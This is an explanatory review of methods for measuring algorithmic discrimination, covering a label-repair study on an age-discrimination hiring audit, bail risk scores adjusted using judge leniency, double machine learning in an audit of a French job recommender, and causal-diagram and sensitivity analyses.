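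The audit sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. Applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and otherwise had comparable résumés. Compared with the youngest applicants, the middle group's callback rate was 18% lower and the oldest group's was 35% lower.

Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups. In the data they used, 2,505 of 13,401 young applicants got a callback (18.7%), compared with 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14.0%). If employers had ignored age, the two rates should have been about equal. The audit therefore shows roughly the net number of callback decisions that age changed, but not which decisions they were.

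They then trained two kinds of model to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its recruiters' decisions. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the other was a neural network. Each model selected the 16% of applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback, to match the overall callback rate.

Their measure of fairness was the gap in false positive rates:

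P(D = 1 | Y = 0, young) − P(D = 1 | Y = 0, older).

Here Y = 0 means that the employer did not call. If the gap is positive, the model favors younger applicants over older ones among those who supposedly did not deserve a callback. Sariola and colleagues interpret this as discrimination against older applicants.

An example from the paper shows how wrong labels distort this measure. Suppose 100 young and 100 older applicants got no callback, and the model selects 30 of the young ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that employers had called another 20 young applicants only because they were young, and the model selected 15 of them. Finally, suppose 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved a callback, and the model selected 15 of those.

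With corrected labels, the young group has 120 applicants who should have been rejected, of whom the model selected 45, or 37.5%. The older group has 80, of whom it selected 5, or 6.25%. The gap is now 31.25 percentage points, although the model's selections have not changed.

### Deleting records or changing them

The fairness intervention tested was a common kind of resampling. It randomly deletes from the training data older applicants who got no callback, until both age groups have the same callback rate. On the full dataset, that would mean deleting about 6,300 of 21,945 rejections. It does not change the remaining labels, so an older applicant whom an employer wrongly rejected may well stay in the data as a rejection.

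Sariola and colleagues' alternative changes the labels until young and older applicants have equal callback rates. Each step turns one young applicant's callback into a rejection and one older applicant's rejection into a callback. On the full dataset, this takes about 408 changes in each group and leaves both with a callback rate of 15.6%.

To decide whose labels to change, they estimate how much age mattered for each applicant. They train a random forest on the callbacks and ask it for two predictions per résumé, one with the age set to young and one with it set to older:

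τ̂(x) = (predicted chance if young) − (predicted chance if older).

An applicant whose predicted chance of a callback is 30% if young and 18% if older has an estimated age effect of 12 percentage points. Young applicants with the largest estimated effects lose their callbacks first, on the reasoning that they probably would not have got them if they were older.

The paper calls τ̂ an individual treatment effect, but τ̂ is an estimated average effect for people with the same résumé features, because the audit records only one of each applicant's two potential outcomes.

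### The illusion of fairness

Without any intervention, the random forest had a gap of +3.8 points, against older applicants. The results with an intervention were as follows.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap, audit data | Gap, discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Resampled | Repaired | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 | +4.9 |

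An auditor who used the original labels would conclude that resampling had removed the bias against older applicants and even slightly overcorrected. On the repaired labels, the resampled forest looks no better than the untreated one did on the original labels. Sariola and colleagues call this an illusion of fairness. Training on the repaired labels as well reduced the gap by 60%, from 4.2 to 1.7 points, and lowered AUROC by about one point.

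The neural network followed the same pattern with larger gaps. After resampling, its gap on repaired labels was 9.5 points. The paper's headline figure of roughly 10% comes from this result.

For the last column of the table, the researchers deleted records of older applicants who had received callbacks until the difference in callback rates reached 10 points, about twice the original. Results for the same intervention then differed by 17.1 points between the two sets of labels, up from 7.3. Repairing the training labels still gave the smallest gap when measured on repaired labels, but AUROC fell by about 2.1 points.

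Another experiment imitated ordinary hiring records, in which age correlates with other traits employers care about. The audit had spread Spanish evenly across ages, and applicants who listed it got more callbacks. Sariola and colleagues dropped résumés until 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish. After resampling, the random forest had a gap of −8 points on the original labels and +14.5 on the repaired ones. The neural network's gaps were −11 and +27.

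### Why the repaired labels are not the truth

These results show convincingly that changing a small share of the labels, only about 2% in this repair, can change the sign of an error-based metric. It is much less clear that the repaired labels give the right answer.

The same repair rule shaped both the training labels and the test labels. A model trained on repaired labels learns whatever pattern the rule puts into them and is then tested on labels with the same pattern, an advantage the resampled model did not have. The fall from 4.2 to 1.7 points therefore partly measures how well the model learned the rule.

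The rule also depends on estimates that are probably very noisy. The untreated random forest had an AUROC of 0.576 and the neural network 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A forest that barely predicts who gets a callback is unlikely to estimate accurately how much each callback depended on age.

The paper is also inconsistent about which older applicants should get a callback. According to the text, the repair targets people for whom age was decisive. Among rejected older applicants, those are the ones with a large estimated effect, who would have had a much better chance if young. But the printed algorithm selects the older applicants with the smallest effect, who by the forest's estimates would gain least from being young or would even do better as older applicants.

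This may be a misprint, and the published code would show which rule produced the results. The choice of rule matters because the two rules move the gap in different directions. Older applicants with the smallest effects tend to have a relatively high predicted chance at their actual age, so the hiring model is more likely to select them. Relabelling them as having received a callback turns false positives into correct selections, which lowers the older group's false positive rate and makes the model look more biased against that group. Older applicants with the largest effects tend to have low scores at their actual age, so the model selects few of them and relabelling them would remove few false positives.

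The size of the shift is puzzling too. If the repair changes 408 labels in each group, the most it can move the gap for a fixed set of predictions is

408 / (10,896 + 408) + 408 / (21,945 − 408) ≈ 3.6% + 1.9% = 5.5 points.

The denominators are the numbers of rejected young and older applicants after the repair. The formula gives the largest possible shift, which would occur only if the model had selected nearly all 816 people whose labels changed. Yet the reported gap moved by 7.3 points, from −3.1 to +4.2. With discrimination doubled, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 11.4 points, but the reported shift was 17.1. Either the repair changed more labels than its description requires, or the compared figures come from different predictions or different test data.

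The Spanish experiment has a different weakness because it forces equal callback rates on age groups that are not equally qualified. Sariola and colleagues justify equal rates because the audit made the groups equally qualified, and they say it is unclear what the rates should be when young applicants are better qualified. In this experiment, 90% of young applicants but only 10% of older ones speak Spanish, a skill that employers want, so equal callback rates build a preference for older applicants into the labels. Part of the 14.5-point gap could reflect the value of Spanish.

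In *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, Sariola (2025) made one group better qualified and found that popular interventions that equalise outcomes began to create discrimination when the differences in qualification were real. A repair that equalises labels carries the same risk.

Even with the original audit data, equalizing callback rates is only one possible correction. The repair moves callbacks from young applicants to older ones, which makes sense if employers have a fixed number of interviews. If employers had overlooked good older applicants, the right correction would leave young applicants' callbacks unchanged and give callbacks to about 1,190 more older applicants. That would change the false positive gap again.

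The amount of discrimination may also differ between men and women. The audit in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2015) found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, but considerably less against older men after correcting for biases that had affected earlier studies. A repair with one target for everyone could therefore change too many men's labels and too few women's.

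### Measuring the effect of age without any labels

The audit data allow a simpler test. Because the researchers assigned the ages, we can estimate the effect of age on a model's decisions from the difference between the shares of young and older résumés it selects, as in a name-swap test. This test doesn't use the callbacks, so it doesn't matter whether they were fair.

Based on the reported figures, this test might also show that resampling overcorrected, as it appeared to on the original labels. On those labels, the resampled random forest's false positive rate was 3.1 points higher for older applicants. About 84% of applicants got no callback, so they largely determine each group's selection rate. Unless the forest was much better at picking out the young applicants who got callbacks than the older ones who did, it must have selected older applicants at a higher rate overall.

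Relabelling can't change this conclusion, because it doesn't change which applicants the model selected. Suppose the forest selected older applicants at least as often as young ones. After the repair, both groups have the same share of deserving applicants, so a false positive gap of 4.2 points against older applicants is possible only if deserving older applicants were at least 22 points more likely to be selected than deserving young ones. It would be strange to call that pattern discrimination against older people because of the 4.2-point gap alone.

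An evaluator could also change the age on each résumé and run the model again, but would need to change every input that indicates age. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Sariola and colleagues list both the applicant's age group and the résumé's type among the features their models use. The types include "young", "middle" and "old", and several for older workers moving into less demanding jobs. If the evaluator changed only the age group, the type would still indicate the original age, and the test would miss part of the effect.

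The same overlap may have affected the label repair. If the forest that estimated the individual effects also used résumé type, it had to predict callbacks for a young applicant with an "old" résumé. The audit presumably never sent out that combination, so the forest would have had no examples of it to learn from.

### When nobody knows what would have happened

Audit studies suit hiring because researchers can send employers applications from fictitious people. They can't send fictitious defendants to bail hearings, and court records can't show whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been rearrested if released.

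Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, ask whether a risk score treats Black and white defendants alike when they have the same potential for misconduct. In their data on New York City arraignments from 2008 to 2013, judges released 72% of defendants (76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants). Of those released, 30% later missed a court date or were rearrested. Comparing error rates among released defendants could give the wrong answer, because judges chose whom to release. If judges released only the safest-looking Black defendants but a wider range of white ones, the released groups would not represent everyone who came before the court.

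Let Y\* = 1 if a defendant would commit pretrial misconduct if released, and 0 otherwise. The court observes Y\* only for people it releases. Let A = 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and let the risk score be a weighted sum of inputs such as earlier convictions and the current charge:

R = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β_K X_K.

Many of the risk scores in use for bail have this linear form. Arnold and colleagues define algorithmic discrimination as the coefficient Δ in the regression

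R = α + ΔA + φY\* + ε.

If Δ is positive, Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

### Tracing the gap to the inputs

To see where Δ comes from, run the same regression for each input:

X_k = μ_k + Γ_k A + ψ_k Y\* + ν_k.

Γ_k is the racial difference in input k among defendants with equal misconduct potential. It might be positive for earlier convictions if police and prosecutors had pursued Black people more readily for the same conduct. Now multiply each of these equations by its weight β_k and add them up. The left side becomes the risk score, and the right side becomes

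Σ β_k μ_k + (Σ Γ_k β_k) A + (Σ β_k ψ_k) Y\* + Σ β_k ν_k.

By construction, each error term ν_k is uncorrelated with A and Y\*, so their weighted sum is as well. The result must therefore be the regression of R on A and Y\*, and the coefficient on A is

Δ = Σ Γ_k β_k.

Suppose a score adds 0.2 for an earlier felony conviction and 0.1 for a particular charge. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have the conviction and 5 points less likely to face the charge. Then Δ = 0.10 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015, or 1.5 points. A score can discriminate in this way even if race isn't an input. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found this kind of discrimination in New York from both a machine-learning model and a simpler regression whose training data left out race and ethnicity.

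The formula also suggests a remedy. Arnold and colleagues subtract the racial difference from every input before fitting the model:

X̃_k = X_k − Γ_k A.

In the example, a felony conviction would count as 0.9 for a Black defendant and 1 for a white defendant, and no conviction would count as −0.1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white defendant. Each adjusted input has a Γ of zero, so Δ is zero whatever the model's weights are. The last step is to choose new weights by regressing Y\* on the adjusted inputs.

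Many earlier methods remove all racial differences from the inputs without accounting for misconduct potential. If misconduct potential correlates with race, those methods generally leave a racial gap between defendants with equal potential.

Arnold and colleagues also try two alternatives. In one, they search for the most accurate weights that satisfy Σ Γ_k β_k = 0, so that the inputs' contributions cancel out. In the other, they leave the model unchanged and subtract Δ from every Black defendant's score.

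### Learning about detained defendants from lenient judges

The regressions need only a few averages over all defendants, including those whom judges detained: the share who would commit misconduct, the share who are Black and would commit misconduct, and the average of each input multiplied by Y\*. The researchers therefore don't have to guess what any particular detained defendant would have done.

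They estimate these averages by comparing judges. In New York, defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges nearly at random, so different judges see similar defendants. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a good estimate of the rate for all defendants.

No judge was that lenient, but some released 85% or more. The researchers therefore look at how misconduct among released defendants changes as judges become more lenient, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. Suppose the figures were these:

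| Judge's release rate | Misconduct among released defendants |
|---|---|
| 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 37% |

The same method gives the other averages. For instance, the researchers calculate the share of each judge's released defendants who were Black and committed misconduct, and extend that trend to 100%.

The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. This could fail if even lenient judges detain a small number of exceptionally dangerous people. In the example, a judge released 90% of defendants, and 34% of those released committed misconduct, which is 0.9 × 34% = 30.6% of everyone assigned to that judge. If none of the detained 10% would have committed misconduct, the true overall rate is 30.6%, and if all of them would have, it is 40.6%. Choosing a point within this range requires an assumption about the trend.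 If the most lenient judge had released only 60%, the range would be 40 percentage points wide instead of 10.

The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. If lenient judges set different conditions that made people more likely to return to court, the trend would mix the effect of those conditions with the effect of release. The method does not require judges to agree on which defendants are riskiest. Many studies of this type need that assumption, which may well be false.

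### Results in New York

The conventional score used 12 inputs, none of them race, with weights fitted to data on released defendants. It rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than white defendants with equal misconduct potential. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, every input differed by race, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. At the city's average detention rate, a release rule based on this score would have recommended releasing Black defendants about 5% less often than white defendants with equal misconduct potential.

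The adjusted score removed the 2.5-point difference and reduced mean squared error by 12.1%, but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes. That correction alone reduced squared error by about 12.5% and hardly changed Δ. Adjusting the inputs then removed Δ and slightly reduced accuracy. Arnold and colleagues describe the combined result as a rare "free lunch" because the score became both fairer and more accurate, but a court that had already corrected for missing outcomes should expect no gain in accuracy from the fairness adjustment.

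The conventional score's mean squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.25 for predicting a 50% risk for every defendant. Even after a 12% reduction in that error, the score predicts individual behaviour rather poorly.

The main result held when the researchers used different extrapolation methods. More surprisingly, they found little remaining discrimination even when they built the adjusted score from released defendants alone and ignored the missing outcomes. They take this as a sign that the adjustment can work without randomly assigned judges. That is encouraging, but they could confirm it in New York only because they had an estimate for all defendants to compare it with. In a city without such an estimate, where judges select defendants differently, using released defendants alone might fail undetected.

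Recovering missing outcomes does not correct bias in how outcomes are recorded. Misconduct includes rearrest, so biased policing would distort Y\* as it would the COMPAS records. Y\* would then overstate Black defendants' misconduct, and giving the same scores to defendants with the same Y\* would still disadvantage Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues obtained similar results when they counted only failures to appear in court, which are less susceptible to this kind of bias.

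### A parity metric that needs causal methods

The New York study uses causal methods throughout. Y\* is a potential outcome, what a defendant would do if released, and the near-random assignment of judges makes it possible to estimate averages of Y\* across all defendants. But Δ is still a parity metric, because it compares Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential and doesn't consider what would happen if a defendant's race were different.

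Δ is closely related to equalised odds but slightly weaker, because it averages the racial gap among defendants who would commit misconduct and the gap among those who would not. A score that was two points too high for Black defendants in one of these groups and two points too low in the other could have a Δ of zero.

Δ differs from an effect of race. If a tester changed only the race recorded in a defendant's file, the conventional score would stay the same because it does not use race. This direct effect is therefore zero, even though Δ is 2.5 points. The adjusted scores do use race. In the version that subtracts Δ from Black defendants' scores, changing the record from white to Black would lower the score by 2.5 points.

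Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this puts courts in an awkward legal position. The conventional score may expose them to a claim of disparate impact because it is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted score may expose them to a claim of disparate treatment because it uses race explicitly. The adjustment removes a 2.5-point bias as measured by Δ, but introduces bias as measured by swapping the recorded race.

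## Whether the attribute's effect can be estimated without an experiment

A name-swap test requires a system that the tester can run again and an attribute that the tester can change, and often one of these is missing. Nobody can rerun last year's promotions with different names on the files, for example. A model that never receives an applicant's sex may still make decisions that depend on traces of it in a career history or the text of a CV, where there is no single entry to swap. Without a natural experiment, such as the near-random assignment of judges to cases, analysts have to find people in the existing records who differ in the attribute but are otherwise comparable.

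### What the comparison requires

Let Z be the recorded characteristics that the analyst holds fixed, known as controls. Comparing people with the same Z gives the effect of the attribute A on the decision D if, for every value a,

D(a) is independent of A, given Z.

This condition means that two groups with the same values of the controls Z would have received the same decisions on average if the decision-maker had perceived everyone as belonging to the same group. It fails if Z leaves out a confounder. It can also fail if Z includes something affected by how the decision-maker treated the group.

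The other requirement is overlap, meaning that both groups appear at every value of the controls:

0 < P(A = a | Z) < 1.

Adding controls makes a hidden confounder less likely, but it also makes comparable people harder to find. Twenty yes-or-no controls, for example, have more than a million possible combinations of values.

### A biased rating and a missing certificate

Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and an analyst wants to know how perceived sex has affected their chances of promotion since they joined. Half of each group are strong performers. Supervisors give a high rating to all 50 strong men but to only 30 of the 50 strong women, and a low rating to everyone else. The firm promotes 80% of employees with a high rating and 10% of those with a low one.

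| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high and promoted | 40 | 24 |
| Rated low | 50 | 70 |
| Rated low and promoted | 5 | 7 |
| Promotion rate | 45% | 31% |

The men and women perform equally well, so the entire 14-point gap is due to discrimination. But if the analyst controls for the rating, the gap disappears, as it did with the biased interview scores described earlier.

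Controlling for the rating can even reverse the result. Suppose the promotion panel sometimes notices good work despite a low rating, and promotes 40% of the strong performers whom supervisors rated low. There are 20 such employees, all women. The panel now promotes 13 of the 70 low-rated women (19%) and still 10% of the low-rated men. Overall, it promotes 37% of women and 45% of men. Yet the analyst would find no gap among high-rated employees and a 9-point advantage for women among low-rated ones, because the low-rated men are all weak performers and the low-rated women include strong ones.

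Now take a firm that ignores sex and promotes 60% of people who have a professional certificate and 20% of those who don't. When they joined, 70 of its 100 men had the certificate and 40 of its 100 women. The promotion rates are 48% for men and 36% for women, and the 12-point gap is the difference in certificates multiplied by their effect on promotion:

(70% − 40%) × (60% − 20%) = 12 points.

An analyst whose file doesn't record certificates would report 12 points of discrimination by a firm that had not discriminated at all.

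In both firms, a gap vanishes when the analyst controls for one more variable, so we have to use the history of each variable, rather than the statistics, to tell which analyst is right. Supervisors produced the rating after they knew each employee's sex, whereas employees earned the certificate before they had any contact with the firm. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers can't test directly from data whether they have missed a confounder or included a bad control, so they have to argue from what they know about the subject. The certificate is a good control only for a claim about this firm. If colleges had turned women away from the course, controlling for the certificate would leave the colleges' discrimination out of the estimate.

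### Double machine learning

Real files may hold hundreds of controls that relate to the decision in complicated ways. Double machine learning handles these with two predictive models. Take a system that recommends jobs, let D be the weekly hours of the job it recommends, and let A = 1 for women. The method assumes that

D = g(Z) + τA + ε,

where g can be almost any function and ε is noise that averages zero whatever the values of A and Z. It then estimates τ as follows.

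1. Train a model to predict D from the controls, and call the prediction m(Z).
2. Train another model to predict A from the controls. Its output p(Z) is the chance that a person with these controls is a woman.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves the residuals D − m(Z) and A − p(Z).
4. Regress the first set of residuals on the second. The slope is τ.

Suppose 70 women and 30 men have identical controls, and the system recommends 30-hour jobs to the women and 32-hour jobs to the men. Then m, the average recommendation, is 30.6 hours, and p, the share of women, is 0.7. Each woman has a residual of −0.6 for hours and 0.3 for gender, and each man has residuals of 1.4 and −0.7. Dividing the hours residual by the gender residual gives a slope of −2 for both groups, which matches the two-hour difference.

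The second model is meant to catch controls that the first might miss. A control may be closely related to sex but only weakly related to hours. If the analyst selected controls only by how well they predict hours, this one might be left out, and τ would then include its influence.

Analysts also use cross-fitting: they split the data into, say, five parts and predict the values in each part with models trained on the other four. This is needed because a flexible model partly memorises the people in its training data, which makes the residuals for those people too small.

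If the effect varies between people, the method gives more weight to those whose sex is hard to predict from their controls. The weight is p(1 − p), where p is the share of women among people with the same controls. It is 0.25 where men and women are equally common and less than 0.05 where 95% are women.

A bad control can still bias the estimate. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, simulated datasets with 1,000 cases and 100 possible controls, ten of which mattered. When those ten were confounders, double machine learning recovered the true effect, and a method that selected controls only by their relation to the outcome did badly. In another version, the ten influenced neither the treatment nor the outcome but shared hidden causes with both. Controlling for such a variable creates a spurious association between the treatment and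 the outcome. Double machine learning did worse than the simpler method in this version, because it is designed to select variables related to the treatment. Hünermund and colleagues also found that adding marital status to the controls noticeably changed an estimate of the gender wage gap.

### The audit of a French job recommender

Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, applied this method to MUSE, a recommender developed with the French public employment service. MUSE learns from past hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. It selects 1,000 adverts for each job seeker, then ranks them. Its inputs include the person's number of children, unemployment history and CV text, but not their gender. The service was not using MUSE to issue recommendations at the time of the audit.

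The controls were people's stated job preferences and their qualifications, including desired wage, occupation, contract type and hours, maximum commute, experience and skills. The reasoning was that a recommender should respect people's wishes, but a remaining difference between men and women with the same wishes and qualifications could be a sign of unfairness.

Overlap was a problem because men and women were looking for very different work. A random forest could predict gender from characteristics of this kind with about 88% accuracy. The researchers kept only people whose predicted chance of being a woman was between 5% and 95%, which reduced the sample for the week they studied from 358,682 job seekers to 234,145. The conditional results therefore leave out the roughly one third of job seekers with the most typically male or female profiles.

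The table shows women's average minus men's for the top recommended job. An occupation is "mostly male" if women make up less than 20% of its job seekers.

| | All job seekers | With overlap | With overlap and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract, in points | −4.0 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Mostly male occupation, in points | −41.1 | −21.9 | −3.3 |
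| Distance from home, in km | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Bied and colleagues say that the controls leave 17% of the wage gap unexplained. They get that figure by dividing the 0.4% by the 2.3% gap among all job seekers. But among the people for whom they estimated the 0.4%, the unexplained share is about a quarter.

Their estimates keep the same signs under a different machine-learning method but change in size, so their claim that the results don't depend on the method is only partly right. With XGBoost instead of a random forest, both of which are based on decision trees, the wage gap rises from 0.4% to 1.0%, the gap in hours from 0.4 to 1.0, and the gap in mostly male occupations from 3.3 to 11 points. Calling the remaining gap negligible would therefore require a reason to prefer the random forest.

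It is also unclear whether these numbers are effects of gender. Bied and colleagues grant that gender can't be considered a treatment here. If women ask for lower wages because they expect employers to discriminate, desired wage works like the biased rating, and controlling for it makes the gap look too small. The gap could also look too large. A parent may want a job near a particular school and have nowhere on the form to say so, in which case a missing preference would look like unfair treatment. The safest reading is the descriptive one, that MUSE recommends somewhat different jobs to men and women who give the service similar information about their search.

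Bied and colleagues then compared the recommendations with the jobs people got. With the same controls, women were hired into jobs with 1.1 fewer weekly hours than men, while MUSE recommended them jobs with 0.7 fewer. For mostly male occupations, the gap was 14.1 points in hiring and 5.8 in the recommendations. They found no evidence that MUSE widened existing inequalities.

Distance is an exception that they largely pass over. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than comparable men did, but MUSE recommended them jobs 0.5 km farther away. They write that the recommendations differ significantly from applications only in occupation and hours, but their table also shows a highly significant difference in distance. For women who care about a short commute, this could be the most important result in the audit.

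### Hiding gender from the recommender

The researchers next retrained the ranking stage with an adversary, a second model that tries to predict gender from the recommender's internal representation of a job seeker and an advert. Training minimised

(error in predicting hires) − λ × (adversary's error in predicting gender),

so a larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender. They then estimated the gaps again. The table covers people hired during the test weeks, and the gaps hold the controls fixed. Recall is the share of people whose actual new job was among the system's top 20 recommendations.

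| | Original | λ = 0.001 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage gap | −0.5% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Gap in weekly hours | −0.70 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap in permanent contracts, in points | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gap in mostly male occupations, in points | −5.8 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Recall, men | 33.3% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Recall, women | 36.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Adversary's accuracy | | 85% | 53% |

At λ = 1, recall fell by 1.8 points for women and 1.3 for men. Bied and colleagues describe this as reducing access to employment, more so for women. Given the numbers hired, about 400 fewer women and 250 fewer men would have seen their eventual job in the top 20.

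The phrase "access to employment" is too strong. The test was retrospective, so nobody received the new recommendations or lost a job because of them. Recall measures agreement with past hires, which may reflect discrimination. The paper also gives no margin of error for the half-point difference between women's loss and men's.

The column for λ = 0.001 is more surprising. Nearly all of the reduction in the gaps had already happened there, although the adversary could still identify gender 85% of the time. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger hid gender almost completely, but it did not narrow the gaps further and reduced recall more. On these figures, the weakest penalty clearly gave the best trade-off. Some other change in the retraining, rather than hiding gender, may have narrowed the gaps. Retraining in the same way with the penalty set to zero would help to settle this, but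 the paper's figures for λ = 0 repeat those of the original system.

The researchers ran every version on the same people, so the fall in the gaps is an effect of replacing the model, as in the bank's before-and-after comparison. It is less clear whether the new model made the recommendations fairer, because the adversary penalises every trace of gender, including those that come from people's own wishes. The gap in hours, measured without any controls, fell from 1.9 to 0.3, although men and women often ask for different hours. The gap in how well jobs fit people's search criteria also nearly closed, but the paper doesn't report the fit for men and women separately, so the change could be levelling down, with recommendations fitting men's criteria less well.

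### When the same data fit several diagrams

The MUSE audit's results depended on which variables the researchers counted as legitimate controls. Results also depend on which variables an analyst treats as causes of which others. In the Adult income data, the analysis described earlier treated education as a confounder and weekly hours as a mediator, and it attributed about 16 points of a 19-point gap to a direct effect of sex. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* also contains a second analysis of the same dataset, which treated relationship status and native country as confounders and hours and occupation as mediators. That analysis attributed only 0.5 points of a 17.4-point gap to the total effect of sex, and almost all the rest to confounding by relationship status.

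The second analysis concludes that there is no substantial discrimination, but its diagram is hard to defend. The relationship categories in the Adult data include "husband" and "wife", so men and women barely overlap in those categories. It is also hard to see how marriage could influence a person's sex.

An algorithm that infers a causal diagram from data may not find the right one. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, combined a discovery algorithm with background knowledge to build a diagram for the COMPAS data. Their diagram had no causal route from race to the risk score, so the direct and indirect effects of race were zero before they estimated anything. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and they classified this whole gap as spurious. The study of accuracy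 costs described earlier, which also used COMPAS data, assumed that race influences prior offences and so found an indirect effect. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious route should still count as unfair, which seems right, but a court that relied on their analysis and considered only causal effects would find no effect of race.

Discovery algorithms look for patterns of independence, but different diagrams can imply the same patterns. For example, "sex influences occupation" and "occupation influences sex" both predict only that the two are associated. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to test mitigations in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. For the Adult data, one discovery algorithm left two arrows undecided, which allows up to four diagrams. The researchers fitted 1,000 versions of each diagram with slightly different arrow strengths. They generated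 artificial datasets from these versions and discarded artificial people who were too unlike the real ones. They then searched for two "neighbouring" datasets on which the same mitigation had conflicting effects.

Threshold Optimizer and Calibrated Equalized Odds both adjust a model's decisions after training. The first sets separate thresholds for each group, and the second is designed to narrow gaps in error rates while preserving calibration. In tests across five datasets and three kinds of model, Threshold Optimizer was robust in 5 of 15 cases and Calibrated Equalized Odds in 2 of 15. In one case, a logistic regression on the Adult data, Threshold Optimizer increased the gap in true positive rates by 27 points on one dataset and reduced it by 10 on a neighbouring one.

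These results suggest that testing a mitigation on a single dataset isn't enough, but they don't show that the direction of an arrow determines whether the mitigation works. If the form of the relationships is unrestricted, two diagrams that imply the same independences can describe the same data. Both mitigations use only the data, so they would perform equally well under either diagram. The differences in performance must come from something else, such as the varied strengths of the arrows or the simple equations that Monjezi and colleagues used to fit them. They also searched for the worst pair they could find, so 13 failures in 15 cases doesn't mean that the method would fail on 13 of 15 typical datasets.

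### Training with a partly known diagram

If the data are consistent with several causal diagrams, a developer can try to make a model fair under all of them. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups variables into clusters, such as a set of medical test results, and infers a diagram of the clusters. This requires fewer statistical tests than a diagram of every variable, so there are fewer chances for error. Some arrows remain undecided. If one of them links the protected attribute to education, for example, the analyst can't tell whether education is a confounder to adjust for.

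The method lists the sets of clusters that might be the right ones to adjust for, and estimates the model's unfairness under each. Unfairness here is the distance between the distributions of predictions when the attribute is set to different values, so zero means that changing the attribute would leave the distribution unchanged. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (largest unfairness under any candidate set).

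In simulated data with five clusters and linear relationships, this reduced the true unfairness from 0.259 to 0.060, compared with 0.071 for deleting the protected attribute. On German credit records, it reduced estimated unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014, while AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.829.

The simulations are stronger evidence than the tests on real data, because Chikahara knew the true diagram in the simulations. To score the models on real data, he had to borrow diagrams from earlier research, and those may be wrong. Guarding against the worst case also helps only if the true diagram is among the candidates. Like Monjezi and colleagues, Chikahara assumes there are no hidden confounders.

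### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with a limit on how strong they could be. The analyst chooses a limit, calculates the range of effects compatible with both the data and that limit, and relaxes the limit until the conclusion changes. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes the range for a given limit as the tightest interval that the data and the limit allow. If the limit allows no hidden confounding, the interval shrinks to a single number.

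Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive such intervals for direct, indirect and spurious effects. Their example is a model that predicts prison sentences from data that lack the defendant's housing situation, family background and birthplace. They write the limit as Γ. In a simple version with two groups, Γ = 2 means a hidden trait can be at most twice as common in one group as in the other among people with the same controls, and Γ = 1 means it is equally common in both.

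At the firm that promoted 48% of men and 36% of women, an analyst who doesn't know about the certificates would estimate the effect of sex as 12 points at Γ = 1. A hidden qualification that completely decided who was promoted would need to be only a third more common among men to produce the same records (48/36 = 1.33). Once Γ reaches 1.33, the interval includes zero and the analyst can no longer rule out that the firm ignored sex. The actual certificate has a weaker influence on promotion, so it takes a larger imbalance to create the gap, with women lacking it twice as often as men.

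The data don't determine the right value of Γ, but measured variables can provide a benchmark. *Long Story Short* (2021) expresses the strength of a hidden variable as the share of the remaining variation it would explain. An analyst can then ask whether a hidden variable is likely to matter more than a measured one, such as years of experience. The MUSE audit's comparison of random forests with other methods doesn't address hidden variables, because all the methods used the same controls and a missing preference could have biased all their results.

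The same procedure can test other assumptions, including those behind parity metrics. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examines wrong labels, people missing from the data, and other policies of the same institution that affect outcomes, such as the interest rate a bank sets after approving a loan. For wrong labels, the limit applies to the share of recorded outcomes that differ from the true ones. A program searches all causal models within that limit for the metric's smallest and largest values.

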